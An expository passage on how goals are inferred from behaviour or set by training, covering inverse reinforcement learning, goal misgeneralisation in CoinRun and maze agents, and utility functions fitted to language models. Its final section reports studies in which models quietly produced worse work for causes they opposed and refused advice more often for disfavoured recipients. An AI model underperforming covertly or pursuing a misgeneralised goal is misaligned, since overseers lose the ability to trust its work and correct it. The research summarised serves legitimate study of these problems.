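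Hinrichs and colleagues concede that in the laboratory the voltage and the gas supply come from outside. I am also not sure the example meets Montévil and Mossio's definition, which requires at least two constraints that depend on each other. A string and the flow it channels look more like one constraint and one process. If researchers can't easily agree on whether a cloud of dust is closed, closure needs a clearer test. Montévil and Mossio describe a complete list of an organism's constraints as a "theoretical horizon", and advise biologists to apply the term "closure" to the largest closed set they know of.

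López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a test in six steps. The researcher specifies which behaviour to explain and over what period, separates the constraints from the faster processes they act on, and draws a diagram of which constraints maintain which. She then disturbs each constraint to see whether the behaviour changes as the diagram predicts, and checks whether the system can restore that constraint without outside help. Finally, she repeats the analysis with other reasonable ways of dividing up the system.

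Such a diagram of *E. coli*'s steering implies that a cell without CheY should almost never tumble, and that a cell without CheR and CheB should still detect attractant but be unable to reset itself. Both predictions are correct. The diagram also implies that many other changes should make no difference. For instance, removing an enzyme that digests milk sugar shouldn't affect how the cell swims towards aspartate. Experiments could therefore disprove the claim that these five constraints determine when the cell tumbles, unlike the claim that the whole organisation determines behaviour.

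*E. coli* can't steer solely by how well its whole metabolism is running, because α-methylaspartate attracts it even though it can't digest this chemical. A handful of proteins does the steering, and the rest of the cell contributes mainly by supplying them with parts and energy. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* nevertheless questions the usual assumption that chemotaxis is independent of metabolism. *E. coli* has only five types of receptor but responds appropriately to about fifty chemicals, which is hard to explain by receptors alone.

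α-methylaspartate also separates the optimisation account from the account in terms of constraints. Imagine a laboratory that keeps *E. coli* for thousands of generations in dishes with α-methylaspartate on one side and food on the other. Anyone who knows how the receptors work will predict that the first cells gather on the wrong side. Someone who knows only that selection favours cells that feed well will be wrong about those cells, but probably right that their distant descendants will ignore the useless chemical. Over one cell's life the design of the receptors is a constraint, and over thousands of generations it is something that selection can change.

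## Inferring or setting an agent's goal from outside

Biologists worked out how *E. coli* steers by taking its machinery apart, but an outsider who wants to help a person usually has to infer what that person wants from behaviour alone. With a computer program, the outsider may instead want to choose the goal in advance. Both tasks are hard, partly because many different goals lead to the same behaviour in the situations anyone has looked at.

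### The chess player who always loses

Suppose a man loses every game of chess he plays. Perhaps he wants to lose and is very good at it. Perhaps he wants to win, but his judgement is so bad that he always picks the worst move. Or perhaps he doesn't care about the result and moves his pieces out of habit. All three explanations fit every game so far, and all three predict that he will lose the next one. But how a friend should help him depends on which explanation is true. Teaching him to pick better moves would help if he wants to win, but would work against him if he wants to lose.

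Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose that she already knows the whole policy, including what the man would do in positions he has never reached. Their first theorem states that

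$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward function } R \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ with } p(R)=\pi$$

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. Let *p* be the planner that outputs the agent's policy π whatever reward function it is given. Pairing *p* with any reward function then produces the same behaviour.

The three explanations of the chess player are three such pairs:

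- He gets a reward of 1 for losing, and his planner maximises reward.
- He gets a reward of −1 for losing, and his planner minimises reward.
- He gets no reward for anything, and his planner always outputs the same policy.

The first two are reversed versions of each other. For any planner *p*, we can define a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. So for every explanation of someone's behaviour, there is another that fits equally well, in which he wants the exact opposite and plans against what he wants.

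Watching the man away from the chessboard would not settle the matter. If he takes £10 when someone offers it, he seems able to get what he wants, which suggests that he wants to lose at chess. But he might hate money and plan backwards about it too, or he might plan well about money and backwards about chess. Most of us would dismiss both ideas, though nothing he has done refutes them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider the problem worse than the ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Watching a perfect planner in enough different environments removes some of those, but this ambiguity can remain however many environments one observes.

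### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this with pairs made up of a planner and a reward function. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length *K* of the shortest program that describes it, as in AIXI's prior, and found that the simplest pairs include useless ones.

The argument has two steps. Anyone who has a pair that fits can calculate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. And anyone who has the policy can write down the habit explanation by adding a short instruction to ignore rewards. If *c* is the length of these small additions, *p*_π is the planner that always outputs π, and (*p*, *R*) is any pair that fits, then

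$$K(p_\pi, 0)\;\le\; K(\pi)+c \;\le\; K(p,R)+2c$$

The habit explanation is therefore within a few bits of the shortest possible explanation. So is a pair that gives the man a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, much like the function that fits the twitching robot.

A sensible explanation is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices, but a sensible explanation must also specify how much of each price reflects what the person thinks the item is worth and how much comes from the irrelevant number.

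Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the small additions take 20, and a sensible pair takes 1,300. The habit explanation then takes at most 1,020 bits. If each extra bit halves the probability, the habit explanation starts out at least 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. More data can't change this ratio, because both explanations fit all of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are long, citing evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in Allais's lottery problem, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If a short rule could extract the sensible pair from behaviour, it would be odd that nobody has found it after thousands of years of interest in human rationality, though someone still might.

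That would not remove the mirror image, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing a pair takes only a few bits, so "wants to win, plans backwards" is always about as simple as "wants to lose, plans well".

As with AIXI's prior, a contrived programming language could reverse the result by making the sensible pair the shortest. But the designer of such a language would already have to know the sensible pair.

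A helper who doesn't know the reward function also can't rule out a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes his loss at least half as large as the largest loss possible. For example, the chess player's friend can give lessons in winning or in losing, and if he tosses a coin to decide, he does the wrong thing half the time.

### What remains unknown when the planner is known

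Most methods of inferring goals avoid the chess player's problem by assuming a planner. Researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. A function that gives zero reward for everything always qualifies, just as a constant utility function fits every policy.

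*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a proposal to look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This rules out zero reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviours equally good. If a robot walks to the end of a corridor and stops, for example, zero reward gives it no margin over a robot that stays put, while a reward for reaching the end does. But the method also assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, and people's behaviour often isn't.

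Later methods therefore usually assume a *noisy* planner, one that chooses better actions more often but not always. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about the reward under each assumption, even with unlimited data. In the paper, the reward can depend on both the action and the state that follows it.

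| What the observer has | What she still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Every action that a perfect planner considers best in each state | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| The choices of a noisy planner | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | The unit of reward, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, much more |

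"Shaping" means adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving. Suppose a woman walks from the park to a shop and then home. She might get a reward of 10 for arriving home and nothing for reaching the shop. Or she might get 4 for reaching the shop and 6 for going home from there, and lose 4 if she goes back to the park. If we ignore discounting, every route from the park to her home totals 10 under both reward functions, so we can't tell from her walks whether she likes the shop.

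Comparisons with mistakes in them are more informative than perfect ones, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. On the usual model, someone who picks B over A 73 per cent of the time values B about 1 unit more, and someone who picks it 88 per cent of the time values it about 2 units more. A person who never makes mistakes picks B every time in both cases, so we learn the order of the options but not the distance between them, which we need to choose between gambles. The calculation works only if mistakes follow the exact pattern the model assumes.

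Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If two reward functions make the same policy best, and we only want to compute the best policy, it doesn't matter which one we learn. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose, as long as the environment stays the same.

Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose a gambler can press a button that flips a fair coin. His reward might be 1 whichever way the coin lands, or 100 for heads and −98 for tails. Both average 1, so he behaves the same way in either case. If the coin instead lands heads only 10 per cent of the time, the first reward function still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 98 = −78.2. A helper who had learned the second function would then try to stop him from pressing the button.

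We can choose other numbers for heads and tails that keep the average at 1 with the old coin but give any average we like with the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old one's, data from the old one don't constrain the average reward in the new one at all. This result holds only if rewards can depend on what happens after the action.

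Data from several environments can help. If we learned that the gambler's average reward was 1 with each coin, he must get 1 for heads and 1 for tails, since no other pair of rewards gives both averages. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a general proof that when environments differ enough in this way, a learned reward function will carry over to a new environment even if some ambiguity remains.

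### How far assumptions narrow the choice

These results take the planner as given, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit either the perfect planner or the noisy one. This mismatch can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a man would like to be in bed by eleven but stays up until one for thirty nights in a row. If going to bed early is worth 1 unit more to him, a noisy planner would stay up 27 per cent of the time, so thirty late nights would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. An observer who assumes a noisy planner will therefore conclude that he prefers to stay up, while one who allows for a planner that overvalues the next hour can conclude that he'd rather go to bed and keeps giving in.

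Owain Evans and colleagues have built methods that infer particular biases of this sort together with the person's preferences. These methods work for biases that someone has described in advance. Another approach is to treat apparent biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution optimized for, which they don't.

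Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer goals. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would determine the rest. For example, if we assume that people are seldom reliably worse than chance at getting what they want, we can discard the explanation that the chess player wants to win. We'd still have to decide whether he wants to lose or is acting out of habit.

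Evidence from outside a chess player's games could help us infer his goal. If he studies his opponent's position for twenty minutes before a blunder, habit is a poor explanation. We could also ask him what he wants. But his answer is another piece of behaviour, and someone who chooses the actions that least serve his goal would also say the opposite of what he wants, so we have to assume that people usually tell the truth. Scanning his brain, or reading the code of a chess program, would still leave part of the problem unsolved. The code might show a search through possible moves, which rules out a fixed habit. It might also show that the program picks the move with the lowest score. We could then describe it as a program that wants high scores and fails, or one that wants low scores and succeeds. Only the second description is useful, but we choose it because we assume that the search serves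 the program's goal.

Beliefs add a further unknown, as they did for the medical AI that Bellot and colleagues describe.

### A coin at the end of the level

According to the forum post *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, newcomers to AI safety may be misled by the confused idea that a designer can easily set a program's goal by writing its reward function. A classic video game experiment shows what can go wrong with this approach.

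CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained programs cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must dodge obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates as many levels as needed, so a program can't succeed by memorising a few.

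Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on levels like these until it reached the coin reliably. Then they put the coin in random places. The network still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. However, it missed the coin less often than a network that could not see the coin would have.

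The researchers had specified the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example to distinguish two problems. In goal misspecification, the designer rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the trained program pursues the wrong thing in new situations even though the reward was correct. The two can occur together.

While the program plays, a separate training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The reward is not shown to the network, whose only input is the picture on the screen. After training, the numbers stay fixed. AIXI, by contrast, uses its reward function to calculate every action. The reward in CoinRun could affect the network only through the situations that came up in training. In all of those, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same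 moves and earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't distinguish between them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce whichever goal is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or brings success more often. In another of their games, a mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained it where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, then tested it where keys were plentiful. The mouse went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

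When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program went for it much more often in the test, and larger shares helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the program go for coins anywhere. In a maze, however, a mouse trained to find cheese near one corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large region in training.

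A program may also be able to correct itself later. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that kept learning in the levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there, and went for the coin.

### Which goal did the program have?

An observer could describe the CoinRun program's goal as "go right", but its behaviour also fit other goals, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and continued to the right.

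They could also look inside the program. Their training method uses two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. If any part of the system resembles a utility function, the critic does. The designers rewarded getting the coin, but the critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no detectable difference. The actor went right, so someone who took the critic's estimates for the program's goal would have wrongly predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

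To distinguish this kind of failure from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues used the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues had tested on the triangle and its balloons. They ran three policies in a small grid and estimated the probability that each was an agent. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that always returned to the goal's old position and for one that found the goal wherever it was. It was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. A program with the wrong goal is therefore as recognisably goal-directed as one with the right goal. This is worrying because a capable program can use its skills to pursue the wrong result, whereas a confused one mostly causes accidents.

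### How much variety is enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explained why including a small share of varied levels in training may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 per cent of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner misses out in at most 1 per cent of the mazes, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds the exact best policy, and if it gets only within 0.02 of the best, it could produce this one. The mouse will then fail in most of the mazes it later works in if the cheese is usually elsewhere.

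This proves only that the wrong goal can appear, so they also ran experiments to see whether it does. In two of their three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked for CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Their remedy is to change which levels the program sees. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels on which the first does much worse than it could have, a shortfall they call regret. The corner-runner has zero regret in ordinary mazes and up to 1 in the rare ones, so the adversary keeps choosing the rare ones until the mouse goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst regret to within 0.02 of its minimum, the policy will be within 0.02 of the best in any mixture of levels the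 adversary could choose.

In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and measure regret. The best version in the experiments could calculate exactly how well a perfect player would do, and it kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. A more realistic version estimated the perfect player's score from the best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high score by luck, this estimate was so misleading that the method did worse than ordinary training.

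The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which is a strong assumption outside a maze. A designer who has never imagined a situation has probably not checked what reward her function assigns to it.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Designers often train a program on one task and then on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a program ends up with the goal it was trained on last. They used programs that find coloured shapes in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. They trained 108 programs, most of them on one object and then on another. They then put each program in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this for 276 pairs of objects, using many objects the program had never seen in training.

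The programs' choices were mostly consistent, even though the training had never rewarded a choice between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each program, using the method that rates chess players. In about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the program would reach more often. So something like a utility function predicted each program's behaviour in new situations fairly well, but it differed from the reward function in the last stage of training because values from the first stage persisted.

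They explain this with a simple model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a target. Suppose the target is 6, every value starts at zero, and all features rise equally fast. After training on red crosses, red and cross are each worth 3. If the program then trains on black crosses, these start at 3 because cross is already worth 3. The remaining 3 is split equally, so black rises to 1.5 and cross to 4.5, while red stays at 3 because nothing lowers it.

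A red cross is now worth 7.5 and a black cross 6. The model predicts that the program will choose the red cross about 82 per cent of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only black crosses. If the two stages are reversed, the program will prefer the black cross.

Brown and Young's full model lets some features rise faster than others and training on one affect another. It has 57 adjustable numbers in total for the 298 programs in the larger set they used to fit it. When they fitted it only to programs with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of programs with two. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a real but small effect.

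These experiments used small networks in mazes, with one training run for each sequence, and the results may depend on details of the setup. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but colour mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a program to find a yellow line, and when it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

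Brown and Young's result is encouraging for prediction, since ten numbers for each program gave much of the predictive power of a network with 4.8 million parameters. It's less encouraging for steering a program by changing its reward at the end, because the designer can't know what the new reward will do without also knowing what came before it.

### Something for an outsider to hold

The designers in these experiments controlled everything about their programs, including the network, the levels and the reward, but still didn't get the goal they had chosen. tsvibt anticipated this situation in his essay on what determines a mind's effects, where he calls it a "shell game" to answer that the mind's manufacturer determines them. If the mind can find new ideas and grow by itself, making it is not enough to determine what it will do.

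He rejected the whole mind and its environment as an answer because it gives an outsider nothing specific to act on. If someone asks where a computer does addition, answering "in the computer" is true but doesn't help them. Similarly, a complete list of which neurons fired doesn't tell us why a person moved her hand, if the answer we need is that she was trying to snap her fingers.

We need a theory of what determines a mind's effects because we can't run the mind, observe everything it would do, and keep adjusting it until we are satisfied. We can't test even a list-sorting program on every possible list. The CoinRun designers adjusted their program until it performed well, but they learned nothing from this about how it would behave on levels with the coin elsewhere.

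Changing almost anything in a mind will change its effects a little, so tsvibt narrows the question by looking for something whose influence is decisive, in that the other details hardly matter once it is fixed. It should also be small enough for an outsider to handle, and the outsider should be able to know that it has this influence. It also has to be the kind of thing people care about, and he doubts that individual neurons or the numbers in a network qualify, since nobody has wishes about those. In his later essay, he warns that people who ask for a "rudder" can lose sight of the original question.

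He leaves open what determines a mind's effects. It could be an object stored somewhere in the mind, a virtue the mind holds to, a balance between opposing tendencies, or a procedure like that of a parliament. He also allows that some minds may contain nothing small that determines their effects. An outsider who wanted to choose the effects of such a mind would have to understand most of it.

A critic can object that we don't need to answer this for minds in general. Programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, even though they can't check an arbitrary program, and designers might likewise build the kind of mind that has a rudder. In his essay, tsvibt allows for this by also asking for just one mind that people could build and whose effects they could specify. But he thinks that a designer who managed it would have had to understand how the rudder works, so the question still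 needs an answer.

Nothing in CoinRun met all his requirements. The reward function was small, and the designers understood it perfectly, but it wasn't decisive. The critic could be inspected too, but after training the actor chose its moves without using it, so changing the critic's estimates would not have changed the actor's behaviour. The ten numbers that Brown and Young assign to each program come closer, because they are few and they predict its choices. But they describe the program in a model and are not settings in the network, so an outsider can't set the value of red to zero there and has to train the program again and see what it does.

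## How the task changes the preferences language models express

Ten numbers were enough to predict most of a small maze program's choices between coloured shapes. Researchers have also fitted utilities to language models, which are far larger and do far more varied work. They have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then try to fit one utility function to its answers. This usually works for the most capable models, and the function predicts further answers to the same kind of question well. It predicts choices less reliably when the model makes them as part of another task, such as writing a news article.

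### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In this kind of research, a model "prefers" the outcome it chooses more often, whether or not it has feelings about either.

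A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the two outcomes. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies somewhat from one choice to the next, with mean μ and variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities follow independent normal distributions, the language model picks *x* rather than *y* with probability Φ(*d*), where

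$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*.

Suppose every outcome has a variance of one half, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. A model chooses the kayak over $10 in 69 per cent of cases, and the fall in poverty over the kayak in 84 per cent. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, we can give the $10 a utility of 0, the kayak 0.5 and the fall in poverty 1.5. We would then expect the model to choose the fall in poverty over the $10 in Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent, of cases. If it chose the $10 half the time instead, no utilities would fit all three results, whatever the variances.

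500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. So this kind of utility function can fail to fit, unlike the one written for the twitching robot.

When asked to choose between two outcomes, language models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so these answers count as a 50–50 choice, as if the model were indifferent. They found that the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better, which supports interpreting these answers as indifference.

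### Larger models fit one function better

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models, 18 of them open-source. The more capable the model, the better a single utility function predicted its choices. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin and then stuck to the result, its preferences would form a cycle, as the fruit trader's did, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

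The larger models' choices also fit expected utility theory more closely. The utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average utility of its prizes. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election. Larger models also valued some states as means to others, in proportion to how likely those states were to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

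Two further tests went beyond choosing "A" or "B". In one, the model answered open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In the other, Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear formulas to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The model therefore contains information about the ranking, but this test doesn't show that it uses that information to choose.

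The researchers also changed a model's choices by fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens. On questions it had not trained on, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, it chose its own highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the fine-tuning.

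A newer model gave similar results. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had GPT-5.1 compare 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. The fitted utilities matched 92.79 per cent of its preferences, and only 0.22 per cent of the sampled sets of three descriptions formed a cycle.

None of these choices had consequences, since the models never received what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this by making 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. Models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences,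 because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

Together, these results are strong evidence that capable models have stable rankings, at least when someone asks them directly what they prefer. A utility function summarizes the answers, predicts new ones, and helps specify what fine-tuning should change.

### The same choice as part of a task

People usually give language models a task, and the model makes value-laden choices while doing it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) calls this task the deployment context and compares five: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a neutral condition with only the question. The first line of the prompt set the task, and a line after the two options told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from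 five models.

In their first experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on six traits, including "vibes", how interesting their culture was and life expectancy. For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, which gave 60 tests per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

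They also checked whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made a significant difference in 5 per cent, about what chance alone would produce.

The second experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own future. Every model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context. Each model's ranking stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Outcomes such as nuclear war ranked near the bottom in every context.

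Within that broad order, an average of 60.8 per cent of outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

The exchange rates between outcomes shifted even when their order did not. Suppose that no change has a utility of 0 and that, in the neutral condition, preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5. Preventing the death then has twice the utility of the money. If the money's utility falls to 0.6 in a Reddit post, preventing the death still ranks higher but now has five times the utility, so the exchange rate has shifted by a factor of 2.5.

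Trhlik and colleagues calculated this factor for every pair of outcomes by dividing the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The typical shift between any two contexts, rather than the two extremes, was a factor of 1.55. Some of this variation must be noise, because five estimates of the same quantity always differ a little. But each utility in each context was estimated from 980 choices, so noise probably doesn't account for most of it.

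Exchange rates matter for safety because they include some of the most alarming findings about language models. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, using a somewhat different method based on how utility grows with the number of lives. They had checked that their utilities stayed similar when they translated the prompts into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long stretches of unrelated programming text. None of these changes gives the model a reason to choose differently, but asking it to write a Reddit post might.

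The neutral condition, which uses bare questions, produced rankings that differed from the rest more than those of any other context except the Reddit post. A developer who measures utilities only with bare questions is therefore relying on a rather unusual context, and the results don't represent an average of the others.

When a model chooses differently in a Reddit post, its preferences may have changed, or it may have the same preferences but be predicting what the person who asked for the post would want it to say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. Someone who only wants to know what the post will say doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but someone who wants to change what it says does, because correcting a belief about that person is different from changing a preference.

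### Making an outcome better

A utility function should also predict preferences involving outcomes it was not fitted to. If a model prefers a new drug that relieves a disease over some other outcome, it should prefer a drug that cures the disease over that outcome at least as often.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes taken from the Mazeika study. They wrote six versions of each outcome, three less desirable and three more desirable than the original, to form a ladder of seven steps. Human reviewers and a second language model checked the order of the steps, leaving 100 ladders. The tested models then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

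The three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, passed 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent when they could reason first. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the medium-sized model did best in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are. They think the real test is whether a model's preferences extend to new cases.

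Their test is strict, as they acknowledge. A model fails if it chooses one version in 50 per cent of trials and the next better version in 48 per cent, even if it otherwise chooses better versions more often. A Thurstonian utility function might still describe such a model quite well, so the result is compatible with good average predictions, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between utilities. The model compared the same outcomes with and without reasoning, so the large improvement with reasoning came from how it reached its answer.

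### From choosing to working

If preferences influence a model as goals influence a person, they should affect more than the model's answers about what it prefers. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice on donating, without telling them to act on their preferences.

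The advice followed the preferences closely. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Models also more often refused to give advice when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks in which the models had to act as agents, preferences made no detectable difference. The close match between the models' preferences and their advice is less surprising because recommending one of two recipients is very similar to saying which one you prefer.

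Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the effect on work more directly. They fitted utilities to seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome.

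Each comparison paired two entries by the same model on the same task, one where the sponsor's outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and one where it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome went with each. Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), where chance is 50.

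This could have happened because the models were already writing as well as they could, or because the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Other versions of the experiment rule out both:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
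| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when the prompt urged them to. A bonus could change how often the manager investigated complaints, but the equivalent offer had no reliable effect on these models.

The result for harmful causes shows that a model's values can affect the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and left out entries in which the model refused the task. The remaining entries were still worse on average than those written for no cause. A model that objects to the purpose of a task might therefore do worse work without saying so, which is itself a safety concern.

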